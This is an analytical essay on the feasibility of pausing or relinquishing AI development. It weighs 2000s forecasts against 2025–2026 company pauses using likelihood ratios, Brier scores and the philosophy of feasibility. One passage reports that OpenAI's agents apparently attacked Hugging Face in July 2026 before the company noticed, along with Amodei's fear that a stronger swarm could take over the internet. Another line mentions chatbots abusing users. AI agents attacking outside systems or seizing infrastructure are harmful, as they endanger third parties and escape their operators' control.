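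| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Signatories asked | Until conditions are met | Yes | Halt, never begun | Yudkowsky: halting needs everyone |
| End of pause pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic | Permanent so far | No | Promise withdrawn | Kurzweil: competition drives development |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Amodei's essay, July and September 2026 | Signatories; Amodei | Not fixed | Yes, if adopted | Slowdown, proposed | Bostrom: change the pace |
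| Training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks | No | Halt of one kind of training | Dertouzos: stop when danger is imminent |
| Riskier exercises paused, August 2026 | Anthropic | Several weeks | No | Halt of some exercises | Dertouzos |
| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Eleven days at most | No | Halt for the most capable models | Dertouzos; Kurzweil |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | OpenAI | Open-ended | No | Halt of one release | Kurzweil |
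| Refusal to slow AI, September 2026 | Trump | – | – | Neither | Yudkowsky: slowing is difficult |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Two governments | Continuing | Both states | Neither | Joy: verification can be solved |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | No end date | Six signatories | Neither | Yudkowsky and colleagues: "difficult to enforce" |
| Pretraining delay, from November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks | No | Slowdown | Kurzweil; Bostrom |
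| Wait before using new models in research, November 2026 | Anthropic | 14 days per model | No | Slowdown | Bostrom |

The brief stops contradict the idea that competition rules out any restraint. Kurzweil had not quite claimed that, since he accepted fine-grained relinquishment. Anthropic's 14-day wait is close to an example of this for AI, because it forbids one use of a new model for a limited time and allows the rest. The stops don't show whether a worldwide ban could work, because nobody attempted one.

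Dertouzos had expected people to stay ready to stop when danger was imminent. OpenAI did stop twice, and quickly the second time. The first case is less reassuring because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not work out that its own systems were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Little harm resulted, but Amodei thought a similar swarm with greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

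Anthropic's measures most clearly match Bostrom's advice to alter the pace and order of development. The company delayed work that makes models more capable and moved its staff to work that protects against them. But the delay was only six weeks, about a ninth of a year, and Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The heads of two leading companies now want some kind of limit, which Yudkowsky did not foresee when he predicted that the AI community would fight such measures. Amodei would still rather block models that cross some capability threshold without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power, though Diario TI notes that he gave no values for the thresholds. He also thought self-regulation insufficient, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Yudkowsky made the same argument about one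 defector, and Amodei concluded from it that compliance should be compulsory.

Joy hoped for inspection but expected companies to resist it on grounds of commercial secrecy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that roughly this happened after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators full access. The laboratories let the evaluators in but gave them less access than an employee would get, partly to protect their intellectual property. These were friendly inspectors whom the companies had chosen, so inspectors from a rival state would presumably get less.

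### Two readings of the same pauses

People who think restraint is possible can point to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both acknowledged that slowing down lost them some ground to competitors. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to satisfy, and no accident had forced it to act. Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory also offers an explanation of how restraint could spread. Responsible practices attract good staff, and other companies copy them to keep up. OpenAI's promise on evaluators fits that account. If rivals imitate a cautious company, the responsible party in Merkle's argument does not disarm itself by going first.

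People who think restraint yields to competition can object to nearly every example. Anthropic withdrew a binding promise and replaced it with experiments that it can end. The wait it adopted was less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wanted lawmakers to impose. OpenAI paused after breaches that it had to repair anyway, much as an airline grounds a faulty aircraft. It was selling Astra within days of restarting its largest run. Amodei and OpenAI both wrote that larger steps require common rules.

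The second reading explains more of the details, especially the length of the pauses. No pause in the record lasted longer than the lead that Amodei says one American company typically has over another. Competition seems to have determined how long a company could pause, but not whether it could pause at all. That claim is weaker than Kurzweil's image of suicide, but stronger than the companies' praise for each other's caution would suggest. Anthropic's delay is the hardest for this reading to explain, because nothing obliged the company to accept it.

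Amodei's view on feasibility is also awkward to use as evidence. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Like More, he joined a forecast to a value judgment. Thezvi asked him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, his argument depends mainly on his other objections, not on feasibility. He also runs one of the companies that would have to agree to a pause, so his forecast that a pause is infeasible helps to make it true.

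Only a stop that lasted until a competitor caught up would distinguish between the two readings, and no stop had lasted that long by December 2026. Anthropic's delay could do so if the company extended it past January while its rivals kept training.

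## How much can one outcome say about a stated probability?

The lack of a general moratorium on AI is little reason to favor More and Yudkowsky over Joy. People who thought a moratorium hopeless and people who thought it merely less likely than not all expected to see none, so its absence is weak evidence about which of them judged the chances well.

### Two forecasters and one moratorium

Suppose that in 2000 a sceptic put the chance of a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI by the end of 2025 at 1 percent, and an advocate of relinquishment put it at 30 percent. No moratorium came. The probability of that outcome was 0.99 if the sceptic's figure was right and 0.70 if the advocate's was. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another, is therefore 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4.

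Readers can update their opinion of the two forecasters by multiplying their starting odds by this ratio. A reader who began with no preference, at odds of 1 to 1, ends at 1.4 to 1, or about 59 to 41 in the sceptic's favour. A reader who began 75 percent confident in the advocate should still be about 68 percent confident.

A moratorium would have been far more informative than its absence. The advocate had given it a probability of 0.30 and the sceptic 0.01, so the ratio would have been 30 to 1 in the advocate's favour, moving a neutral reader to about 97 to 3. The sceptic took a large risk and gained little when no moratorium came, because the advocate also thought that result more likely.

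The neutral reader would need about nine independent cases to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, since eight give 16 to 1 and nine give almost 23 to 1. In each case, the sceptic would have to have given a moratorium a 1 percent chance and the advocate a 30 percent chance, with no moratorium following. Such cases are hard to find and rarely independent, because the same few great powers can block most treaties.

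Splitting the 25 years into single years doesn't add evidence. If the advocate spread the 30 percent evenly over the period, each quiet year gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.014, and the 25 ratios multiply to the same 1.4.

### Scoring the two forecasts

Weather forecasters faced this kind of question long before anyone forecast AI. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that verification had been controversial for more than half a century, and that one of the main difficulties was agreeing on a scale of goodness. The scale he proposed is now called the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is usually the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

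| Forecaster | Score if no moratorium | Score if a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, 1 percent | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.99² = 0.9801 |
| Advocate, 30 percent | 0.30² = 0.09 | 0.70² = 0.49 |

No moratorium came, which moves even odds between the sceptic and the advocate only to 59 to 41 in the sceptic's favour. The advocate's Brier score is 900 times the sceptic's (lower is better), but the ratio between two Brier scores has no useful meaning. The useful comparison is between average scores over many forecasts.

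Suppose the true chance had been 30 percent, as the advocate said. The sceptic would still have had the better score 70 percent of the time. But over many such cases the sceptic would average 0.29 and the advocate 0.21, because the sceptic would score very badly whenever a moratorium occurred. If the true chance had been 1 percent, the sceptic would average 0.01 and the advocate 0.09. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, which is the main reason for using the measure, but a single result gives no average to compare.

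### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who claims a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. It is hard to know whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. But if we look at all the battles for which generals gave that figure, we can check whether they won about 70 percent of them.

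The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The average Brier score is 0.199, which divides into three parts. Reliability, 0.012, measures how far the stated probabilities were from how often the events happened, so lower is better. Resolution, 0.061, measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and is subtracted from the sum of the other two. Uncertainty, 0.249, depends only on how often the events happened overall. In the top row, two of the eight events forecast to have no chance happened. With a single forecast, the share of events that happened can only be 0 or 100 percent, so even a perfectly calibrated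 forecaster who said 30 percent would look wrong.

Small probabilities take the most cases to test. Suppose a sceptic says 1 percent and someone else says 5 percent, and we start with even odds on who is right. It would take about 73 independent non-events to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. There have not been 73 proposed moratoriums on technologies as tempting as AI.

Researchers can measure how well people with similar habits of judgment perform in general. Friedman collected more than 60,000 assessments from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials of NATO countries and their partners. Statements that these officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 58 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of the participants would have done better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. The officials were answering surveys rather than advising a government,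 so the figures describe their intuitions. Studies of professional work have had mixed results. One found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts were underconfident, and another found that American estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were quite overconfident at first but later improved.

These results count partly against the dismissers and partly for them. "Practically zero" expresses more certainty than 90 percent does, and people who feel that certain are often wrong. But Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, which he suggests may help explain why people overrate the chances of a change in the status quo. A moratorium would be such a change, so this bias would make the advocate's 30 percent too high.

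### Forecasts without a number or a date

None of the dismissers gave a probability for a moratorium or relinquishment of AI, so a grader has to supply one. Some institutions publish scales that match phrases to probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything up to 1 percent, and American intelligence analysts use "almost no chance" for 1 to 5 percent. More's "practically zero" would fit either phrase. Yudkowsky's "impossible" is zero if taken literally, but people also call a plan impossible when they mean nobody should count on it, which could cover probabilities of 5 percent or more.

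The next table compares several readings with the advocate's 30 percent.

| What the dismisser meant | Ratio after no moratorium | Ratio if one had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.43 to 1 for the dismisser | Dismisser refuted outright |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.43 to 1 for the dismisser | 300 to 1 for the advocate |
| 1 percent | 1.41 to 1 for the dismisser | 30 to 1 for the advocate |
| 5 percent | 1.36 to 1 for the dismisser | 6 to 1 for the advocate |
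| 20 percent | 1.14 to 1 for the dismisser | 1.5 to 1 for the advocate |

The middle column barely changes among the first four readings, so the absence of a moratorium can't show which of them was best. The choice of reading matters much more for judging whether the writer's confidence exceeded the evidence of the time. Given the mixed record of restraint up to 2008, someone could defend an estimate of 5 percent, but not zero. Yudkowsky was therefore overconfident if he meant his words literally, but not if he meant them loosely. In the second case, readers who took him at his word would still have come away with a worse estimate than his own.

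"Difficult to enforce", the phrase he and his colleagues used in 2010, is even vaguer. Someone could use it while believing there is a 30 percent chance of success, in which case the dismisser and the advocate agree and there is nothing to test. Joy's description of verification as difficult but not unsolvable is just as vague, and a grader who reads More's words strictly has to read Joy's the same way.

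Friedman found similar biases whether officials expressed their judgments in words or in numbers, so avoiding figures does not protect a writer from overconfidence. It does rule out most methods of checking the forecast. The World Meteorological Organization's reference guide, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, lists probabilistic methods for forecasts such as the chance of rain, but for worded outlooks it lists only inspection by eye and sorting into categories.

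More set no deadline when he wrote that people "do not and will not agree", which causes a separate problem. A moratorium as late as 2090 would refute him, and no number of years without one before then could finally prove him right. Suppose the sceptic's 1 percent and the advocate's 30 percent had covered the whole century. If the chance were spread evenly, the absence of a moratorium through 2025 would give a ratio of only 1.09, which moves even odds to 52 to 48 in the sceptic's favour. The ratio would be smaller still if governments were likely to act only once AI had become frightening, as Dertouzos advised and Amodei now argues. A grader has to choose a date before looking at the result, and 2030 is a fair one because Joy expected an intelligent robot to be possible by then.

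### Barnett's 10 to 50 percent

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who was arguing against an indefinite pause on AI, gave a forecast that is much easier to score. He put the chance between 10 and 50 percent that society would impose legal restrictions, with no fixed expiry date, that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no government intervention. He defined advanced AI as AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below $25 per subjective hour.

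He also described how this might happen. Governments could write an indefinite pause into law. They could extend a temporary one, as Germany did after 2011 with a nuclear moratorium meant to last three months. Or they could regulate so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban, which he thought had roughly happened to American nuclear power.

At 10 percent, the bottom of his range, Barnett's Brier score would be 0.01 if no such restrictions came and 0.81 if they did. At 50 percent, the top, it would be 0.25 either way. The middle of the range is 30 percent, the same as the advocate's figure. But the range is so wide that, if no such restrictions came, the likelihood ratio between its two ends would be 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, more than the 1.4 between the sceptic and the advocate.

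His forecast has gaps too. He set no deadline for the restrictions, and measuring a ten-year delay requires estimating when AI would have spread without them. The forecast can fail early if cheap and very capable AI is soon in general use, but it cannot come true until more than ten years after unrestricted companies would have made such AI widely available.

Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, and that maintaining one for more than a few decades might require a global police state, much as Kurzweil had argued. But Barnett gave the restrictions up to a 50% chance, so a person can think restraint is harmful without thinking it is unlikely.

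### What forecasters say when they are wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics, most of whom had doctorates. According to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked each expert how likely three possible outcomes were, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. He then scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't.

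The experts Philip Tetlock studied barely did better than someone who gave each of three outcomes an equal chance, and they did worse than a simple rule predicting that the recent past would continue. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview from Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when experts were 90 percent confident, they were right about 70 percent of the time.

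Anyone who predicted each year that there would be no AI moratorium, because there had been none the year before, would have been right every time so far without any argument about defectors or economic suicide. So the dismissers earn credit for their arguments only where those arguments led them to predict something this simple rule would not.

In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock quoted two of the excuses his experts gave for their failures, "It almost went my way" and "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances". People on both sides of the relinquishment debate could use these excuses.

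Either side can say that what it predicted almost happened. An advocate of restraint can point to the heads of two leading AI companies asking for limits in November 2026. A dismisser who expected small groups to build powerful AI on ordinary machines can point to the 2012 network, trained on two gaming cards, that started the boom. This excuse has merit only if a record from the time shows how close the event came. Such a record exists for one of Joy's examples, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which was not close to passing the US Senate in 1999. It needed 67 votes and got 48.

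Someone whose forecast has failed can say that only the timing was off. Joy thought molecular assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, and he could still say that they are coming. Advocates of relinquishment can say that a treaty will follow once AI has frightened enough people. If governments agreed on a treaty in 2030, More could answer that he had meant the politics of his own day. Some of the experts Tetlock studied also claimed that the long run would prove them right. Collins points out that they held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. Joy and More also disagree, so the long run cannot prove them both right.

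A forecaster can defend a failed prediction as the right mistake to make. Joy could say that it was better to warn about nanomachines that never came than to ignore them, and Yudkowsky could say that Friendly AI was worth trying even if it failed. Either may be a good defence of the advice, since it can be sensible to prepare for something improbable, but it does not defend the stated probability. Tetlock tried adjusting experts' scores to allow for such excuses, and those who relied on them still did worse than their rivals.

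Collins also reports that many experts called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none offered the same excuse to people who had predicted other events that didn't happen. A grader can guard against this double standard by accepting an excuse from Joy only if they would accept it from More.

Experts also changed their minds too little. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ones. After a surprise, foxes moved their beliefs about 59 percent as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs about 19 percent. The missing moratorium requires a move of only nine points, from 50 to 59, so a dismisser who treats it as proof makes a larger mistake than an advocate who ignores it.

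### Grading a scenario in practice

*2025 in AI predictions*, an online list, includes Aidan McLau's prediction that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. He gave it a probability of 0.6, and the list marks it "False". A forecast of 0.99 would have received the same mark, although its Brier score would have been 0.98 and his was 0.36 (lower is better).

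A more thorough grading covers AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI advances from useful assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even if each is unlikely. Those who dismissed AI relinquishment in the 2000s mostly made vague forecasts.

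In February 2026, Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo checked the scenario's first year in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity they calculated a pace, which is 1 if the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

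The individual results varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, they had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.
- They had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and put the real lead at 0 to 2 months.

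Their grade also depended on choices they made while grading. The pace was 0.75 when they averaged all 15 predictions separately and 0.84 when they took the median. They preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions were about computing power. Progress on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, was 1.04 against one version of their forecast and 0.66 against another, which they had published with an error in the graph.

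The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was low for a different reason. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. Its estimate for late 2025 was therefore close to its original starting point. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters agreed that the poor grade came mostly from revising the level of the speed-up, not its rate of growth.

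Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but this is harder to check. They admitted that some of these predictions were already true when published, and that one was easy. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots abused users without prompting. In 2025 xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had prompted it, and Lifland and Kokotajlo could not decide how far this counted against their prediction.

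Authors who grade themselves may be lenient, but these two published their spreadsheet and counted several results against themselves that they could have excused. Scott Alexander was more generous to Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that Kokotajlo had got it all right, then listed exceptions. For example, the scenario put the United States' restriction of chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it came in late 2022. For a dated forecast, that is a miss, though a less serious one than if the restriction had never come.

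### Testing the parts of a forecast

Because a single outcome tells us so little, it helps to break a forecast into claims we can test separately. For example, Ajeya Cotra built her forecast of when AI would become transformative from estimates of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. According to Alexander's review of it, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on spending and on computing power per dollar, but she put algorithmic progress at 30 percent a year when it was about 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent a year multiplies efficiency by about 3.7 and 200 percent by 243. A grader who looked only at her final date would have learned that it was too late, but not that most of the error came from algorithmic progress, the estimate she had said she was least sure of.

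Testing the parts of a forecast can help settle a dispute only if the two sides disagree about those parts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expect human-level AI later may expect the same benchmark scores as everyone else but think benchmarks mean less. In that case, the scores can't settle the disagreement.

Dividing a forecast can also distort it. In another of Tetlock's exercises, experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers to the simple question added up to 1, as they should. When they considered detailed stories involving elections, referendums and recessions, the total averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes. Each story seemed plausible by itself. Dividing a lasting ban into Barnett's three routes could lead to the same mistake. If the routes do not overlap, giving each one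 20 percent would imply a total of 60 percent, which is above the top of his own range.

A list of obstacles can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If a treaty needs five steps and each has an even chance, multiplying the chances gives about 3 percent. But governments that have agreed to negotiate and accepted inspectors are more likely than others to take the remaining steps, so the real probability would be higher.

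Participants in the 2000s debate made many claims that they could have turned into separate forecasts. Suppose the sceptic had given an 80 percent chance, and the advocate 40 percent, that a leading AI company would promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind and then withdraw the promise within three years. Anthropic did this, which favours the sceptic by 2 to 1. Suppose the sceptic had also given a 20 percent chance, and the advocate 50 percent, that a leading company would delay its next model without an accident forcing it to. Anthropic did this too, which favours the advocate by 2.5 to 1. The absence of a moratorium favours the sceptic by 1.4 to 1, so if the three outcomes are treated as independent, the combined ratio is 1.4 × 2 / 2.5, or about 1.1 to 1 in the sceptic's favour.

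Those percentages are invented, and both events involve the same company, so they are not really independent. If Joy and More had each written down a dozen such probabilities in 2000, the results would now be better evidence of their judgment than the absence of a treaty is. A grader who chooses the claims today, knowing what happened, can get almost any total.

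## Can a claim that restraint is infeasible be tested if nobody tried it?

Joy complained in 2000 that people were not yet trying to change course, and More replied that they would never agree to relinquishment. Both may have been right. No government is known to have tried to halt AI development worldwide, so More's forecast has held up so far, but nobody has seen how such an attempt would turn out.

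The philosopher David Estlund distinguishes "it will not happen" from "it cannot be done". Estlund (2021) gives the example that he won't dance like a chicken during a lecture. The dance is easy, so his refusal doesn't show that he can't do it. He argues that a society's failure to meet a standard likewise gives no information about whether it could.

### Feasibility as the chance of success

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, proposed that an action is feasible for someone who would have a reasonable probability of success if they tried. Brain surgery is infeasible for someone with no medical training, who would fail even after trying hard. They rejected the idea that "feasible" just means "likely" because of cases like that of a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday and miss his daughter's hockey game, even though going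 is feasible for him.

*Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) defines ability in nearly the same way. A person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up.

On these definitions, More's remark that people will not agree does not show that relinquishment is infeasible, because it is about whether they would try. Yudkowsky's argument about defectors is relevant to feasibility, because he describes a halt that fails when one builder defects, even though nearly everyone supports it.

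More's forecast still counts against Joy's plan. Estlund denies that human selfishness can refute a theory of justice, but he also holds that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. Joy's plan was an institutional proposal, with inspectors and a code of conduct, so a critic could grant that states were able to carry it out and still object that they wouldn't.

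Estlund borrows a case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter that fits the AI companies. Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to review a book and then write the review. But if he agrees, he will never write it, so many people think he should decline. Similarly, a company might be right to stop if its rivals stopped too, but wrong to stop by itself if Merkle was right that this would leave the work to careless people. So even if a general halt is feasible, that does not settle what one company should do alone.

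*Feasibility* (Stemplowska 2016) quotes two tests from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility*. Under the first, something is feasible if it conflicts with no hard constraint, meaning an obstacle that nobody could overcome. Under the second, it is more feasible the more likely an attempt would be to succeed despite soft constraints, which people can work around or change.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives both tests as formulas. An outcome O passes the yes-or-no test if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that makes O most likely. The laws of logic and nature are hard constraints, and so is the absolute limit of a budget, though budgets can grow. Her main soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural.

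A worldwide halt to AI breaks no law of nature, so it passes the yes-or-no test, and Yudkowsky's "impossible" is false if he meant it in that sense. But passing gives Joy's case little support. Lawford-Smith thinks the test must be weak, so that nobody rules out a very good outcome by mistake, and that it will therefore probably rule out little. The degree of feasibility matters more. In 2008 the soft constraints on a halt included an industry that earned money from each improvement and the lack of any institution with the power to inspect software laboratories. There may also have been a temporary hard constraint, if nobody then knew how to tell dangerous AI research from ordinary programming.

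Other philosophers call a proposal infeasible if people could achieve it only with unacceptable consequences. On their view, Kurzweil's claim that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop these technologies would count as a claim of infeasibility. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, objects that how bad the consequences are is a separate question, because people may have to consider a terrible option when the alternatives are worse. Someone who thinks the choice is between a police state and extinction is in that position.

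### Governments that cannot bring themselves to try

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood argues against the definition he had proposed with Brennan in 2007. He imagines Alarice, a concert pianist with a pathological aversion to the tune *Chopsticks*. She would play it perfectly if she tried, so the 2007 definition makes it feasible for her, but she is psychologically incapable of deciding to play it. Southwood thinks people use feasibility claims to mark out what is worth deliberating about, and that a decision Alarice cannot make is not worth deliberating about. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, a draft paper, makes the related objection that a definition that assumes an attempt leaves out whatever stops people from making one.

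Someone who dismisses AI restraint could say that governments are like Alarice. Perhaps no American or Chinese government, whoever led it, could bring itself to give up a technology that its rival might keep. On Southwood's account, a halt would then be infeasible for them. On Estlund's, it might still be feasible, because he holds that people may be able to do things they cannot bring themselves to do. Southwood has argued that Estlund's case for this fails.

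Stemplowska offers a way to tell unwillingness from inability that is easier to check. She calls a person merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get them to try, even one nobody could offer, such as immortality. A person is unable if no incentive would work. For example, someone close to death from exhaustion can't stay awake even if promised a whole world.

Governments probably count as unwilling on this test. In the spring of 2020 many of them closed much of their economies within weeks because they feared an epidemic. A government certain that AI would soon kill its citizens would presumably order its companies to stop building it. Trusting a rival government to do the same would be harder, and the epidemic closures did not require that trust. Stemplowska also requires, in the published abstract, that the agents know how to perform the action, and nobody has yet shown that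 governments know how to find every hidden computing cluster.

### Whose attempt counts

These definitions all require someone who could try, but no single person or government can halt AI everywhere.

More wrote as if the agent were the whole human species. Stemplowska shows that the 2007 definition gives absurd results for such a group. She imagines everyone on the planet who is able to do so touching their nose next Tuesday. If everyone tried, they would likely succeed, so the plan counts as highly feasible, and as more feasible than a football team scoring a goal from a planned move. A halt to AI is even easier in this sense, because refraining from training a model takes no skill. If everyone who might build a dangerous AI tried not to, nearly all of them would succeed. Under this definition, a halt is one of the most feasible projects ever proposed, but that doesn't help anyone decide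 whether to pursue it.

Lawford-Smith avoids this result by holding that only an individual, or a group with a procedure for making joint decisions, can have an action available. A fruit-pickers' union can save a vineyard's grapes before they go bad, but people who have agreed on nothing don't count as an agent that could do so. She treats other people's motives as a soft constraint on the agent, but not the agent's own motives. It is therefore highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim letting them leave.

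The choice of agent can therefore change the answer a great deal. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the American government seriously tries to bring about a worldwide halt, a 30 percent chance that China joins if the US tries, a 50 percent chance that every other country with the means then joins too, and a 50 percent chance that the ban holds once they have. The chance of a halt is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 percent.

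| Who has to try | Chance that they try | Chance of success if they try | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 10% | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| The United States and China together | 3% | 25% | 0.75% |
| Every country with the means | 1.5% | 50% | 0.75% |

Every row of the table describes the same world, and only the group changes. A larger group is more likely to succeed if it tries, but it is harder to get the group to try. Stemplowska assumes, for simplicity, that an action is feasible only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of success. By that standard, a halt is infeasible for the United States but feasible for all the countries together, so a dismisser and an advocate could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether to call a halt feasible.

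Brennan and Southwood warned in a footnote that people often say "we" when they mean particular other people, and that the group can change mid-argument. Joy seems to have meant the whole species by "we" when he described what had to stop. Yudkowsky was mainly advising people who might fund or join a small project, and for them a worldwide halt was about as infeasible as he said. But his readers could easily have thought he meant it was infeasible for anybody.

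Political change can also happen without anyone organising it. Southwood suggests that democracy in Equatorial Guinea might realistically come about only through institutions that evolve gradually and that social norms then sustain. Climate scientists' long reluctance to study geoengineering was an informal norm of this kind. If a similar norm against some kinds of AI spread among researchers, AI could stop advancing in those directions without anyone trying to stop it, and a definition of feasibility based on trying would not describe this outcome.

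### What the missing attempt shows

Let t be the probability that someone makes a serious attempt at a worldwide halt, and p the probability that the attempt succeeds. There are three possible results:

- Nobody tries, with probability 1 − t.
- Somebody tries and fails, with probability t(1 − p).
- Somebody tries and succeeds, with probability tp.

Nobody has tried so far, and the probability of that result, 1 − t, does not depend on p. Suppose two people agree about t, but one thinks p is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 50 percent. Both gave the same probability to what happened, so the likelihood ratio between their views of p is exactly 1, and a neutral reader should stay neutral. The same is true for any two values of p and any number of years without an attempt.

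People who forecast a moratorium are estimating the product tp. The imaginary sceptic who gave 1 percent might have put both t and p at 10 percent, and the advocate who gave 30 percent might have put t at 60 percent and p at 50. The lack of any attempt then favours the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. The sceptic earned that credit by predicting that people would not try. A reader might trust the sceptic's estimate of p a little more, but only because of the sceptic's record as a forecaster, since no treaty has been tested.

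The derivation assumes that t would have been the same whatever the value of p. That assumption fails if people did not try because they correctly saw that they would lose. Suppose governments would have attempted a halt with 60 percent probability if it had an even chance of success, and with 10 percent probability if it had a 2 percent chance. The lack of an attempt then favours the low value of p by 2.25 to 1, so a reader who started at even odds ends up about 69 percent confident in the low value. If governments had no idea what p was, the ratio is 1.

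For the 2000s it was probably close to 1. There is no known record of a government in that decade weighing the chances of a halt and giving up. The nearest thing is the consensus against restraint that Chalmers remembered from West Point. Most people with the power to try had other reasons not to. They did not expect powerful AI soon, or they wanted it, as More did. Estlund's claim that failing to act shows nothing about ability is too strong as a general rule, because people sometimes hold back for good reason, but it fits this case quite well.

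### Did the dismissals discourage an attempt?

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. A claim that AI restraint is infeasible could work in the same way by making people less likely to try it. People would then take the lack of attempts as confirmation.

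McGinn argues in *Trying* that nobody can try to do something while believing it impossible. If he is right, anyone who fully accepts that restraint is impossible will never attempt it. Southwood points out that mistaken judgments of this kind are especially likely to last, because people stop deliberating about what they think they cannot do and so never re-examine the judgment.

Doubt that others will join can be enough to make a group effort fail. Battaglini and Palfrey, in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, describe how early participation leads others to expect success and join, while a slow start can lower expectations until the effort fails. Suppose 100 influential people privately want a halt, and each will say so once ten others have. If ten speak first, the other 90 follow, but if only nine do, nobody follows, and an observer would conclude that hardly anyone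 wanted a halt.

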